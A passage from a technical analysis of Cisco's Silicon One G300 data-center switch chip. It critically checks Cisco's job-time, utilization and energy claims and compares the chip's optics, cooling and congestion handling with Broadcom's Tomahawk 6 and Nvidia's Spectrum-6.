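Cisco's "realistic deployment" scenarios suggest a smaller gain. Scenario 5 has the same traffic mix and number of failures as scenario 4, but uses 250-meter cables between switches instead of 1-meter ones. Its chart ends at an overhead of 50%, so random spraying would take at most 112 minutes, compared with 93 for the G300. That would be a gain of at most about 17%, and the same limit applies to scenario 6. Cisco published no job times for either scenario and didn't explain why random spraying did so much better with longer cables.

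### How much the job waits for the network

Cisco's model assumes that the GPUs never compute while data is moving. Cisco says it saw almost no overlap between the two in its Llama run, but training software often sends the first results while the GPUs are still computing the next ones. With perfect overlap, a step takes only as long as the slower of computation and data transfer, plus the other overhead.

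In scenario 4, communication would take 876 milliseconds with random spraying, longer than the 497 milliseconds of computing, and a step would take 938 milliseconds. With the G300, communication would take 474 milliseconds, short enough to overlap completely with the computing. A step would then take 559 milliseconds, and the gain would rise to 40%.

If a job needs only 100 milliseconds of communication per step, random spraying stretches this to 191 milliseconds and the G300 stretches it to 103. Without overlap, the G300 makes the step 12% shorter. With perfect overlap, the gain disappears because both times are well below 497 milliseconds.

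| Network | Cisco's job, no overlap | Cisco's job, full overlap | 100 ms of communication, no overlap | 100 ms of communication, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed traffic, two failed links | 28% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| Mixed traffic, no failures | 16% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Uniform traffic, no failures | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

Most jobs fall between no overlap and full overlap. Cisco chose a job that spends 45% of its time on communication, which favors a better network, but its assumption of no overlap lowers the gain in the mixed scenarios. Cisco acknowledges in the white paper that results will vary with the model, the training method and the size of the cluster. Buyers can use the same formula for their own jobs if they measure how long their GPUs wait for data.

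### Choosing random spraying as the baseline

Cisco has described the baseline for its 28% figure in several ways. In the press release, it compared the G300 with "simulated non-optimized path selection". In one launch post, it called the baseline "advanced packet spray implementations", and in the other it named none. Techzine reported the figure as an improvement over the G200, based on an interview with Kucharewski.

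The white paper supports only the first description. Its baseline is random spraying, which ignores congestion and failures. Cisco says it ran the simulations "on the G300 platform", so both sides of the comparison probably used the same simulated chip. In that case, the 28% measures how much one way of choosing paths on a G300 improves on another. It doesn't measure how the G300 compares with the G200 or competing chips.

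Better methods than random spraying are also available elsewhere. *SpraySense* (2026), a study of how to find partly faulty links, says that many operators already use adaptive routing to spread a flow's packets over all available paths. Random spraying is one of the four versions it simulates, and others take queue length into account, as the G300's local awareness does.

Broadcom's Congestion-Aware Sprayed Traffic feature sends packets over less congested paths and works with standard RoCE. Broadcom's Tomahawk chips also have a global load-balancing feature, according to *Ofan* (2026), a study of load balancing for AI training. *Ofan* notes that in a large network with more than two layers, a switch at the edge cannot detect congestion on some distant links. Cisco simulated only two-layer networks, where this limit would not apply.

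A comparison with these methods would show how much the G300 adds to what customers can already buy. Based on scenario 2, any competing method that learns about failed links quickly should remove most of the G300's advantage in uniform traffic. The G300 might keep more of that advantage in mixed traffic, where congestion beyond the first switch matters more.

### The 82% claim against ECMP

Cisco claims an even larger gain over standard Ethernet with ECMP, saying the G300 cuts job completion time by 82%. In a healthy network, the model gives 255.37 minutes for ECMP and 92.14 for the G300, a cut of 64%. The ECMP exchange takes five times as long as the ideal, as it would if ten 400 Gbps flows shared one 800 Gbps link.

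This is probably the result for ECMP with one connection per transfer. Cisco also simulated ECMP with 128 connections per transfer, which should spread the load much better, but it did not report a job time for that version.

Cisco estimated the result for ECMP with failed links rather than simulating it. It multiplied the result for random spraying with failures by the ratio between ECMP and random spraying in a healthy network, which is about 4.8. Random spraying with two failures takes 1.89 times the ideal time, so ECMP would take about 9.1 times the ideal and the job would last 423 minutes.

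The February edition's chart shows exactly this number and a cut of 78%, but the text of both editions gives 499.67 minutes and 82%. Those figures would require random spraying to have an overhead of about 128% with two failures, while Cisco's chart for that scenario ends at 100%. Cisco listed 82% among its key findings, although 78% is the figure that fits its method.

The extrapolation is doubtful because nothing suggests that a failure would slow ECMP by the same factor as random spraying. ECMP's time depends on the most crowded link. A failure elsewhere may not lengthen the slowest exchange, but one that moves more flows onto the crowded link could cause a longer delay than Cisco estimates.

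In May, Cisco repeated the 82% figure in its post on Intelligent Packet Flow and added that the G300 cuts CCT by up to 87% compared with ECMP. In the white paper, the 87% figure appears in a comparison with random spraying, but the largest cut in CCT in that comparison is about 46%. Compared with ECMP, the simulated cut in a healthy network is about 80%.

### The 33% claim

Cisco's other headline figure, 33%, has even less support. In its launch post, Cisco said the larger packet buffer increased network throughput by 33% in simulations. In the press release, it gave the same number for network utilization and attributed the gain to Intelligent Collective Networking as a whole. Kucharewski told Techzine that the G300 uses the network 33% more efficiently than the G200, mainly because of the buffer, and that this should lead to the 28% cut in job time.

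Cisco has not published the method behind the 33%. The white paper doesn't mention the figure, and none of its scenarios compares buffers of different sizes. Cisco also hasn't explained how the 33% leads to the 28%, which the white paper derives entirely from path selection. Cisco's G300 data sheet gives no number for either utilization or job time.

A network can improve by 33% only if it was using no more than about 75% of its capacity before. With uniform traffic and no failures, even random spraying came within 4% of the ideal CCT, so a 33% gain isn't possible in that case. A buffer could help more in an all-to-all exchange with many senders per receiver, but no one can check Cisco's result until it publishes the number of senders, the burst size and the comparison chip's buffer size.

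### Independent tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the G300 by early December 2026. Cisco's first systems were only shipping by October, so outside laboratories have had little time. The press release includes praise from analysts, and Weckel wrote that the chip significantly boosts network utilization, but these comments came months before customers could buy a system. In later posts, Cisco calls the results "benchmarking", but the figures are the same as in the white paper.

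A useful test would run the same training job on the same GPUs and NICs, first with random spraying and then with the G300's full path selection. The testers could also disconnect a link partway through, add an all-to-all exchange and repeat the job on a Tomahawk 6 or Spectrum-6 switch. Cisco now has working hardware, so it could publish the comparison of the two routing methods itself.

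## The switches, their cooling and their optics

Most customers will buy the G300 inside a finished switch. Every model in Cisco's May slides has 64 sockets for 1.6 Tbps optical modules. Each socket has eight lanes of 200 Gbps, which a module can run as two links of 800 Gbps, four of 400 or eight of 200. The 512 ports of 200 Gbps in the earlier calculations are these 64 sockets, each split into eight links.

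| | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the N9000 line | N9364F-SG3 | N9364F-SG3-L |
| Model in the Cisco 8000 line | 8133 | 8132 |
| Rack | 19-inch | 21-inch Open Rack |
| Height | 3 rack units (133 mm) | 2 open units (96 mm) |
| Power supplies | Replaceable | Built in |

The liquid-cooled version has no fans, according to Techstrong TV's *Cisco Silicon One Powered N9000 Switches with Faraz Taifehesmatian*. It fits 39% more bandwidth into the same rack height, though the rack is wider.

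Neither the press release nor the slides gives the power draw of a whole switch. But *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, by two Cisco engineers (Nowell and Roberts, 2026), puts a conventional 1.6 Tbps module at 25 to 30 watts. A full set of 64 would use 1.6 to 1.9 kilowatts, in addition to the chip's own power.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Removing 3 kilowatts with a coolant that warms by 15 degrees Celsius takes about 166 liters of air per second or 0.05 liters of water per second. An air-cooled switch therefore needs room for fans, tall heat sinks and vents in the front panel, which also has to hold the sockets. A liquid-cooled switch can use flat metal plates with narrow channels instead.

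The sockets use OSFP-RHS, a variant of the common OSFP format (Richard and Velamuri, 2026, *Eliminate Network Bottlenecks with Cisco's UEC-Ready AI Networking*). OSFP-RHS modules have a flat top, and the switch provides the heat sink. Ordinary OSFP modules with built-in fins need a different socket, so customers can't always reuse their existing modules.

The air-cooled version is easier to add to an existing data center. The liquid-cooled one needs coolant pipes and Open Racks, and it has leak sensors. It makes most sense where the GPUs are also liquid-cooled, because with air-cooled switches the operator would have to supply cold air just for them. Wolterweber gave SiliconANGLE this reason for the design and predicted that all future generations of GPUs will use liquid cooling.

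### What an optical module does

An optical module sends data by varying the brightness of laser light to match the signals from the chip. When it receives data, a detector converts the light into a weak current, which an amplifier strengthens. A passive copper cable needs less than 1 watt, but at 1.6 Tbps it reaches only about a meter, according to Nowell and Roberts. Most links between racks therefore have to use light.

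The signal crosses a circuit board and a connector between the chip and the module. This weakens the pulses and smears them into one another, which makes the four voltage levels hard to tell apart. Most modules therefore contain a digital signal processor, which determines each pulse's original level and sends a clean pulse with the right timing. Engineers call these modules "retimed".

The processor also measures the quality of the electrical and optical signals separately, so an operator can tell whether a fault comes from the switch or from the fiber and the far end. In one of Cisco's tests, a module's error rate varied by a factor of up to 100,000 between restarts until engineers changed its firmware. Nowell and Roberts warn that such jumps could make a link drop out in a real network.

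But signal processors use a lot of power, and modules account for a growing share of the total. Nowell and Roberts compare a 640 Gbps switch from 2010 with a 409.6 Tbps switch expected in 2028 or 2029. Module power grows 175-fold, while the power of the switch itself grows only 42-fold.

### Leaving out the signal processor

Linear pluggable optics (LPO) have no signal processor, only simple amplifiers. The SerDes circuits on the switch chip process the signals instead. They can do this because they already have to handle the severe distortion that copper cables cause.

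A half-retimed module is a compromise that keeps the processor for sending but not for receiving. Co-packaged optics go further than LPO and move the optical parts next to the switch chip. Nowell and Roberts give these power figures for 1.6 Tbps, all for a reach of up to 2 kilometers:

| Type | Power per 1.6 Tbps | Power for 64 ports |
|---|---|---|
| Retimed module | 25–30 W | 1.6–1.9 kW |
| Half-retimed module | 17–22 W | 1.1–1.4 kW |
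| Linear module | 12–15 W | 0.8–1.0 kW |
| Co-packaged optics | under 10 W | under 0.64 kW |

Cisco claims that LPO cuts module power by 50% and the power of the whole switch by 30%. The 50% figure agrees with the table. The 30% figure follows from it if modules use 60% of the switch's power, which is plausible when every socket holds an optical module. If half the sockets held copper cables instead, the switch's power saving would be about 21%.

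However, both claims are about an 800 Gbps module, which uses eight lanes of 100 Gbps. The module would run a G300 switch's lanes at half speed, so a switch full of these modules would carry only 51.2 Tbps. The 30% saving therefore doesn't apply to a G300 running at full speed.

That would require linear modules with 200 Gbps lanes, which are harder to build. Richard and Velamuri mention linear optics among the 1.6 Tbps modules for the new switches but give no power figures. Nowell and Roberts expected half-retimed modules to come first at this speed. The specifications for half-retimed modules were still unfinished in February. These modules would save roughly 30% of module power, or about 18% of the switch's total power.

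LPO has other limits:

- **Signal quality:** nothing cleans up the signal on the way, so flaws in the chip, board, connector and optics add up. Quality also varies from socket to socket.
- **Compatibility:** it is harder to combine parts from different makers. Both ends of a link must use the same type of interface, so the NIC or switch at the other end has to support LPO too.
- **Monitoring:** the operator loses some measurements and test functions.
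- **Reach:** Cisco lists its linear module for distances of 500 meters to 2 kilometers, while its retimed modules can cover 10 kilometers or more.

Losing monitoring matters more in AI clusters than elsewhere because one bad link can delay a whole job. An operator has to weigh the lower power bill against faults that take longer to find.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

In co-packaged optics, the electrical signal travels a very short distance before it becomes light. NVIDIA, which uses this design in some of its switches, says the signal loses about 4 decibels, so about 40% of its power arrives. NVIDIA also says the design uses as little as 9 watts, in line with Cisco's estimate.

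In a presentation for Nvidia, Shainer (2025) claimed that these switches are 3.5 times as power-efficient. That is about right compared with retimed modules, which use 30 watts per port, while co-packaged optics use 9. Linear modules use 12 to 15 watts, so co-packaged optics are only 1.3 to 1.7 times better than those. In a 64-port switch, co-packaged optics would save more than 1 kilowatt over retimed modules but only about 200 to 400 watts over linear ones. Nowell and Roberts describe the two designs as variants of the same idea.

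The main drawback is maintenance. A technician can replace a faulty pluggable module in minutes, but a fault inside the chip package may mean replacing the whole switch. Customers also can't choose between copper and fiber for each port, or between module suppliers. To reduce the risk, designers put the lasers in separate, replaceable modules. Shainer claims that Nvidia's design needs only a quarter as many lasers, which leaves fewer parts to fail.

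Cisco chose pluggable modules for the G300 switches, and its engineers expect both pluggable and co-packaged optics to remain in use. If linear pluggable modules work well at 200 Gbps per lane, customers could get most of the energy saving of co-packaged optics and still replace modules themselves. If the linear modules don't work well at that speed, co-packaged optics will have a much clearer advantage.

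### Where the 70% comes from

Cisco's largest energy claim is that the liquid-cooled G300 systems are nearly 70% more energy-efficient, with one system replacing six older ones. Elsewhere in the press release, Cisco credits "new optics" as well as liquid cooling, but it doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

The older switch is presumably the N9364E-SG2, which has 64 ports of 800 Gbps, as the retailer CCS Media lists it. Two of these have 102.4 Tbps of ports between them, but they cannot exchange traffic at full speed without giving up some of those ports. To do the job of one large switch, they have to form a small leaf-and-spine network:

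1. Each leaf uses half of its 51.2 Tbps for outside connections, so 102.4 Tbps takes four leaves.
2. The other halves add up to another 102.4 Tbps, which fills two spines.

That makes six switches with 384 ports in total, of which only 128 connect to the outside. The other 256 are the two ends of 128 internal links. One G300 switch has the same outside bandwidth and no internal links, so the customer needs only a third of the chip capacity and optics. Even if the new equipment used as much power per terabit as the old, it would use 67% less power overall.

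Cisco seems to mean 70% less energy when it says 70% better efficiency, since that is close to the 67% figure. Strictly speaking, 70% better efficiency would mean 1.7 times as much data for the same energy, or 41% less energy for the same data.

If so, liquid cooling, better optics and the newer chip account for only about 3 percentage points. This is surprisingly little, since a newer manufacturing process normally saves power by itself. Cisco may simply have counted switches, or it may have assumed that the six older ones use less power than they would with optical modules in every port.

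An example with assumed numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an older switch uses 1,600 watts: 960 for its 64 modules, 160 for fans and 480 for everything else. Six of them use 9,600 watts. If they are stacked together, they are close enough for copper cables to replace 256 of the modules, which would reduce the total to about 5,760 watts. If a G300 switch with fans uses 3,200 watts, twice as much as one older switch, its power per terabit is the same.

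| Replacement | Power | Saving, older switches linked by fiber | Saving, older switches linked by copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| G300 switch with fans | 3,200 W | 67% | 44% |
| G300 switch without fans | 2,880 W | 70% | 50% |
| Same, with linear 1.6 Tbps modules | 1,920 W | 80% | 67% |

Two different calculations therefore give a saving of about 70%. In one, almost all of the saving comes from having fewer chips and links. In the other, much of it comes from linear optics, which Cisco has not shown working at this speed. The example leaves out the coolant pumps and the building's air conditioning, so it may understate the benefit of liquid cooling.

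The space saving is easier to check. Six older switches are together 12 rack units, or 533 millimeters, high, while the liquid-cooled G300 switch is 96 millimeters high.

A large cluster would save less energy than Cisco's comparison implies, because it needs a network of many switches either way. In the earlier example of 128,000 GPUs with 200 Gbps each, 750 G300 switches at 2,880 watts would use 2.16 megawatts. That is 46% less than the 4 megawatts for 2,500 older switches in three layers, but only 10% less than the 2.4 megawatts for 1,500 older switches in two planes. Buyers should therefore ask for the power per terabit of a fully equipped switch and calculate the total for their own network.

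### A denser module for faster lanes

In October 2026, Cisco (2026) and Nvidia announced plans for a new module format, the Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable (USFP). Its electrical lanes run at 400 Gbps, twice the speed of the G300's. The first version will fit 16 lanes into a module the size of today's OSFP, according to FastNetMon's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce USFP Optics for 12.8 Tbps AI Networking* (2026). It will carry 6.4 Tbps in each direction, four times the capacity of a current 1.6 Tbps module.

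A later version with 32 lanes could reach 12.8 Tbps. *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the same figure for 16 lanes, which is correct only if the figure counts both directions.

Cisco says USFP will be 1.3 times as power-efficient as current optics. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA és Cisco* (2026) reports that the 400 Gbps technology uses 1.5 times as much power, which matches Cisco's figure if each lane carries twice the data. A module with twice as many lanes would then use three times as much power as today's modules, or 75 to 90 watts. TechSpot's *Nvidia and Cisco unveil next-gen network interface* (2026) reports a design limit of 100 watts without an internal cooling circuit, so this module would be within it. At the same efficiency, the 32-lane version would use 150 to 180 watts, so it will need either more efficient parts or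 better cooling.

The connector is also new. Its contacts form a grid, and the high-speed ones touch only after the module is in place, which reduces wear, as 李 explains in *重塑AI工厂互联格局*. The connector should also improve signals at 200 Gbps per lane, but the G300 cannot use the full speed of USFP, which is mainly for the next generation of chips. A chip with 512 lanes of 400 Gbps would need 32 of the first USFP modules, instead of 128 of today's modules.

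Cisco and Nvidia want to turn USFP into an open specification, and the connector makers TE Connectivity and Amphenol are already working on parts. Neither Cisco nor Nvidia has given a date for products. Nvidia also promotes co-packaged optics, so its support for USFP suggests that it expects customers to keep buying pluggable modules for some time.

### Managing the switches with Nexus One

Nexus One is Cisco's management platform for these networks, although the company also uses the name for the whole package of chips, switches, optics and software. The platform combines Nexus Dashboard, which runs on customers' premises, with the cloud-based Nexus Hyperfabric. Richard and Velamuri say the Dashboard combines data from GPUs, NICs, optical modules and switches with records from Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to GPUs. An operator can then check whether a slow training job was using a failing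 link. The Dashboard also scores congestion from PFC pauses and ECN marks. Customers can analyze the data with Splunk, which Cisco bought in 2024, without first copying it to another system. Linear modules would give the Dashboard less data on the health of each link, so customers who choose them to save power would lose some of this monitoring.

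## Competing chips from Broadcom and Nvidia

The G300's main rivals are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6. Both are Ethernet switch chips with the same 102.4 Tbps capacity as the G300, and both reached customers before it did.

| | Cisco G300 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Nvidia Spectrum-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 512 of 200 Gbps | 512 of 200 Gbps or 1,024 of 100 Gbps | 512 of 200 Gbps |
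| Manufacturing process | 3 nm | 3 nm | Not stated |
| Buffer | 252 MB | 267 MB | 256 MB (160 MB elsewhere in the manual) |
| Load balancing | Uses congestion data from the whole network | Uses congestion data from the whole network | Shared between switches and Nvidia's NICs |
| Programmable packet processing | Yes, in P4 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Optics | Pluggable | Pluggable or co-packaged | Pluggable or co-packaged |
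| Power | Not stated | Chip: well below 1,000 W | Whole switch: 1.96–3.94 kW |
| First deliveries | October 2026 (systems) | June 2025 (samples), March 2026 (volume) | July 2026 (systems) |

Broadcom gives the buffer figure for the Tomahawk 6 in *102.4-Tb/s Multilayer CPO Switch with 200G SerDes*, its brief for the co-packaged version of the chip.

### Broadcom's head start

Broadcom (2025) announced the first Tomahawk 6 shipments on 3 June 2025, but these were samples for customers to test. In October it began shipping Davisson, the version with co-packaged optics, which it called the first of its kind at this speed (Broadcom, 2025). The Tomahawk 6 family was shipping in volume by March 2026, according to Broadcom (2026), seven months before Cisco's first G300 systems. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line, had told Gazettabyte that Broadcom expected a lead of six months to a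 year.

The lead looks shorter for finished switches. ServerNews' *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт* (2026) reported that Arista announced its Tomahawk 6 models only in June 2026. HPE was already marketing a Juniper switch with the chip when Cisco launched the G300, according to TechInformed's *Cisco launches G300 chip and extends AgenticOps*.

Nvidia launched its Spectrum-6 switch in July (Tarre, 2026, *NVIDIA launches Spectrum-6 switch for AI factories*). Nvidia names Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first customers, so several of the large buyers Cisco wants had already chosen a rival for at least some of their clusters.

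Broadcom does not appear to have announced a Tomahawk 7 by early December 2026. A fourth company, Marvell, has entered the market with the Teralynx T100, which has 512 ports and the same 102.4 Tbps speed as its competitors (Morgan, July 2026, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*).

### Differences in the hardware

Broadcom builds the Tomahawk 6 from several pieces of silicon. A core piece processes the packets and manages the queues, and smaller pieces called chiplets hold the SerDes circuits. Broadcom can offer 512 fast lanes or 1,024 slower ones by changing only the chiplets. The split also eases the limit on chip size, because the SerDes circuits no longer take up room on the core piece.

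The 1,024-lane version of Tomahawk 6 suits customers who want to keep using optics with 100 Gbps lanes, such as Cisco's 800 Gbps linear module. Using these modules would halve the capacity of a G300 switch, but a Tomahawk 6 switch with enough sockets could run 128 of them at full speed.

Cisco hasn't published the power draw of the G300 or its switches, but Nvidia gives typical figures for complete Spectrum-6 switches:

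| Cooling | Optics | Typical power |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Retimed | 3.94 kW |
| Air | Half-retimed | 3.20 kW |
| Liquid | Retimed | 3.30 kW |
| Liquid | Half-retimed | 2.79 kW |
| Liquid | Co-packaged | 1.96 kW |

With retimed modules, the liquid-cooled switch uses 16% less power than the air-cooled one. Some of that saving may come from the power supply, since the liquid-cooled model takes 48-volt direct current from the rack and the conversion losses occur outside the switch. A G300 switch has the same number of lanes, so it would probably show a similar pattern. This supports the earlier conclusion that liquid cooling contributes little to Cisco's 70% figure.

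Co-packaged optics save much more power, cutting the liquid-cooled switch's consumption by another 41%. This saves 21 watts for each 1.6 Tbps, which matches the difference between a retimed module (30 watts) and co-packaged optics (9 watts). Nvidia advertises five times the power efficiency for co-packaged optics, but the whole switch is only 1.7 times as efficient.

Nvidia also puts four Spectrum-6 chips in one box with 2,048 ports of 200 Gbps. These ports use all of the chips' lanes, leaving none to connect the chips to one another. The box therefore seems to work as four separate switches, which suits a network with four planes.

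### How Broadcom deals with congestion

Broadcom's name for its traffic control features is Cognitive Routing. Kalkunte (2025), in *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters*, describes four parts, all of which were already in the Tomahawk 5:

- **Global load balancing** picks an outgoing link according to congestion along the whole path, including links beyond the next switch.
- **Reactive path rebalancing** moves a flow that is already under way when its path becomes congested.
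- **Fast link failover** steers traffic around failed links.
- **Drop congestion notification** trims a packet that meets a full queue and sends the rest on to the receiver.

The Tomahawk 6 has a second version of global load balancing. Broadcom hasn't published how often its switches exchange congestion data or how quickly they react, so its method is as hard to assess from published information as Cisco's.

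Broadcom promises that the Tomahawk 6 "works with any NIC", which is true for basic Ethernet, but packet spraying needs newer NICs, as it does with the G300. Trimming similarly requires endpoints that can handle trimmed packets. According to Broadcom's brief, trimming performs best with the edge-queued datagram service protocol, which keeps waiting data at the endpoints rather than in the switches.

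For customers with simpler NICs, Broadcom sells a different pair of chips, Jericho for the leaves and Ramon for the spines. Here the switches schedule the traffic themselves:

1. A packet from GPU 1 to GPU 2 arrives at the first leaf and waits in a queue for GPU 2's port.
2. The first leaf asks GPU 2's leaf for permission to send.
3. GPU 2's leaf grants permission only as fast as GPU 2's port can send data out.
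4. The first leaf cuts the packet into small cells and spreads them over all its links to the spines.
5. GPU 2's leaf puts the packet back together and delivers it.

This largely prevents incast from flooding the last leaf. If 16 GPUs all send to one 400 Gbps port, each gets permission for an average of 25 Gbps, and the rest of its data waits at its own leaf. The NICs receive whole packets in order, so standard RoCE works.

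The drawback of Broadcom's scheduled chips is an extra trip across the network to get permission before data can move. This adds a few microseconds, which hardly matters for a 100-megabyte block but can easily double the delivery time of a tiny message. The operator also has to use these chips throughout that network. The G300 is closer to the Tomahawk 6, since both send ordinary Ethernet packets between leaves and spines without making the sender wait for permission.

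### What Nvidia's switches need from the NIC

Nvidia sells its Ethernet switches as part of a platform called Spectrum-X. According to Nvidia's 2023 data sheet, the platform consisted of Spectrum-4 switches, BlueField-3 network cards, Nvidia's cables and a license. The current version pairs Spectrum-6 switches with ConnectX-9 network cards.

The switch sends each packet through one of the less busy ports, and the NIC at the other end writes the data to the correct place in memory even if packets arrive out of order. The switches also send congestion information to the NICs, which use it to slow down. With another company's NIC, the switch still forwards packets, but the customer may lose some of these functions.

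The pairing isn't absolute. Nvidia now advertises a choice of RDMA protocols, and one of the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe runs MRC on Spectrum-5 switches. That cluster uses Nvidia's switches without relying on Nvidia's method of choosing paths.

Nvidia claims up to 95% network efficiency in clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and up to 1.6 times the performance of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". If both figures refer to the same measure, off-the-shelf Ethernet would reach about 59%, close to the 60% to 70% that Del Vecchio described as the usual upper limit in older data centers. Nvidia is therefore probably comparing its product with a conventional network, so its figures are little help in judging how Spectrum-6 would perform against a Tomahawk 6 or a G300.

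### InfiniBand

Nvidia also sells InfiniBand, a separate network standard that became popular in supercomputers. Constellation Research's *Cisco launches Silicon One G300, new Nexus switches, AI ops tools* (2026) names both InfiniBand and Spectrum-X as rivals to the G300.

In an InfiniBand network, the receiving end of each link reports how much buffer space it has free, and the sender transmits no more than that. The switch therefore doesn't have to drop packets when its buffer fills, or send pause messages as Ethernet switches with PFC do. Congestion can still spread backward from switch to switch. Operators also need InfiniBand switches and NICs, which come mostly from Nvidia, and staff who know how to run them.

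Ethernet has been gaining ground on InfiniBand. In All About Circuits' 2025 article *Targeting AI Workloads, Broadcom Reveals ‘World’s First 102.4 Tbps Switch’*, Broadcom's Del Vecchio described a "dramatic transition from InfiniBand to Ethernet" over the previous two years. Broadcom has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's largest GB200 clusters use Ethernet, and Nvidia itself promotes Spectrum-6 Ethernet for its newest GPUs.

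Ethernet chips have also adopted InfiniBand's methods. Broadcom's 51.2 Tbps Tomahawk Ultra, designed for scale-up networks and scientific computing, uses the same kind of credit system for buffer space. It delays a packet by only about 250 nanoseconds and can process 77 billion packets per second, enough to run at full speed with the smallest packets. Cisco has not published the G300's latency or packet rate.

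The Tomahawk Ultra can also carry out part of a collective operation itself, as some of Nvidia's InfiniBand switches do. In the earlier all-reduce with four GPUs, each GPU sent six blocks of 100 megabytes, which took 12 milliseconds. If the switch adds up the lists, each GPU sends its 400-megabyte list once and receives the sum while it is still sending, so the exchange could take little more than 8 milliseconds. The G300's data sheet does not list this function, which weakens Cisco's case for using the chip in scale-up networks.

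### Is Cisco's approach unique?

Cisco says in its press release that the G300 is unique in offering Intelligent Collective Networking. The Register noted in its February report on the launch that rivals already use similar techniques. Broadcom's documents support The Register:

| Cisco's feature | Broadcom's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fully shared buffer | "Unified" buffer of 267 MB |
| Avoiding congestion beyond the first switch | Global load balancing |
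| Avoiding failed links | Fast link failover |
| Detecting links that are getting worse | Monitoring of physical link quality |
| Warning senders of congestion | Fast notification packets, CSIG, packet trimming |

Some of these features are several years old. The Tomahawk 5, which introduced global load balancing, was shipping by November 2022, more than three years before Cisco announced the G300. Cisco's implementation could still be better, but the company hasn't published a test comparing it with Broadcom's.

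Cisco named no Broadcom product in the comparison behind its 33% gain in network utilization, so the figure doesn't support a claim of an advantage over Broadcom. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* presents it as one.

Programmability is the clearest difference between the G300 and its two main rivals. Broadcom's brief lists many settings that a customer can adjust, such as flexible counters and trimming, but no way to write new programs for handling packets. The Tomahawk 6 supports CSIG, SRv6 and trimming, so the G300's flexibility only helps when customers need something that Broadcom did not build in. Marvell also advertises a "programmable forwarding pipeline" for the T100, so Cisco isn't the only company offering programmability at this speed.

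Sameh Boujelbene, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, told TechTarget that programmability lets one G300 design fill several roles. That would help customers who run several kinds of network and want to stock fewer models. Boujelbene praised the Tomahawk 6 similarly in Broadcom's March announcement, so the comments about the G300 don't show a preference for Cisco.

### Three ways of selling a network

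Broadcom mainly sells chips. Its 2025 launch announcement includes statements from more than a dozen makers of switches and network software, among them Arista, Celestica, Juniper, Nokia and Supermicro. A customer can therefore compare several companies' switches built on the same chip. Broadcom also sells NICs and parts for optical modules, but customers don't have to buy them together.

Nvidia prefers to sell the whole system. In its Spectrum-6 announcement, it contrasts a complete platform with "a collection of parts" that customers have to assemble and tune themselves. Buying the complete platform appeals to companies that want a cluster running quickly and have few network engineers. It also means one supplier sets the price of the GPUs, the NICs and the switches.

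Cisco sells the G300 as a chip, in finished switches and with its own software, so it can serve both hyperscalers that design their own hardware and enterprises that want vendor support. But Cisco has a harder time than Broadcom selling chips to other switch makers, because companies such as Arista would have to buy their most important part from a direct competitor. The likely buyers of the chip alone are therefore hyperscalers and their contract manufacturers.

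### Why buy from a second supplier

A cloud company that depends on one switch chip has no alternative if the supplier is late, raises its price or ships a faulty design. A delay can cost more than a discount on the switches would save. At Cisco's estimate of $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU, 128,000 GPUs cost $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion. If the owner writes them off over five years, each month they sit idle for lack of switches wastes $64 million to $85 million. If the cluster needs 3,000 switches at an assumed $100,000 each, a 10% discount saves $30 million once.

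The best argument for buying some G300s may be to have a second supplier, more than the chip's features. A hyperscaler that has tested and approved the G300 can order more if Broadcom runs short, and can use that option in negotiations even if Broadcom has enough supply.

The testing required discourages buyers from adding a second company's switch chip. An operator has to check each chip with every NIC and optical module it uses. With three NICs and four types of module, that means testing 12 combinations for one chip and another 12 for a second. Engineers also have to learn a second set of tools and faults. SONiC reduces the work, but each company's chip still has its own driver software and bugs.

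Mixing chips within one network is also difficult because Cisco's and Broadcom's congestion signals are proprietary. If an operator replaced half the spines in a Tomahawk network with G300s, the leaves would probably get no usable congestion reports from the G300s. The operator would have to use methods that both chips support, such as ECMP and ECN, and leave any further congestion handling to the NICs.

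Multiplane networks make it easier to use switch chips from two suppliers, since packets never cross from one plane to another. In a four-plane network for 128,000 GPUs at 800 Gbps each, an operator could build one plane from 750 G300s and the other three from Tomahawk 6 chips, and each plane could use its chipmaker's own signals. However, MRC sends equal amounts of data over every plane, so a slower plane would hold back the others. The operator would also need to confirm that the NICs work equally well with both chips.

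### Cisco also sells Nvidia's chips

Cisco's Nexus 9300 switches use Silicon One and its Nexus 9100 switches use Nvidia's Spectrum chips, as Narcisi reported in October. IEEE ComSoc wrongly places the G300 in the 9100 line. The 9100 is an exception to what Bob Wheeler of the research firm LightCounting told Gazettabyte in 2025, that Nvidia sells switches, not chips.

Cisco and Nvidia also sell complete AI systems together as Cisco Secure AI Factory with Nvidia. In August 2026, Cisco added liquid cooling and a choice of network chips, Nvidia's Spectrum-X or its own Silicon One (Albertson, 2026, *Rack-scale AI*). The expanded range is aimed at neoclouds and government-backed clouds (Dotson, 2026, *Cisco expands rack-scale secure AI factory infrastructure for neocloud and sovereign clouds*), two of the groups Cisco also wants as customers for the G300. The partnership also covers optics, through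 the planned USFP format.

Although Cisco competes with Nvidia in networking chips, it also sells a switch built on Nvidia's Spectrum chip. Many customers want the network design that Nvidia has tested with its GPUs, and they could buy those switches from Nvidia directly. Cisco has to buy the chip, but it keeps the sale of the hardware, its management software and the support contract. In return, Nvidia gains access to Cisco's enterprise customers.

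Cisco now also sells the 9100, a switch built around another company's competitor to the G300, so an order for a Cisco AI system may not include Cisco's own chip. If customers keep choosing the 9100, Cisco will depend on another company for the central part of its AI switches, as it once depended on Broadcom.

### What sales and market share figures count

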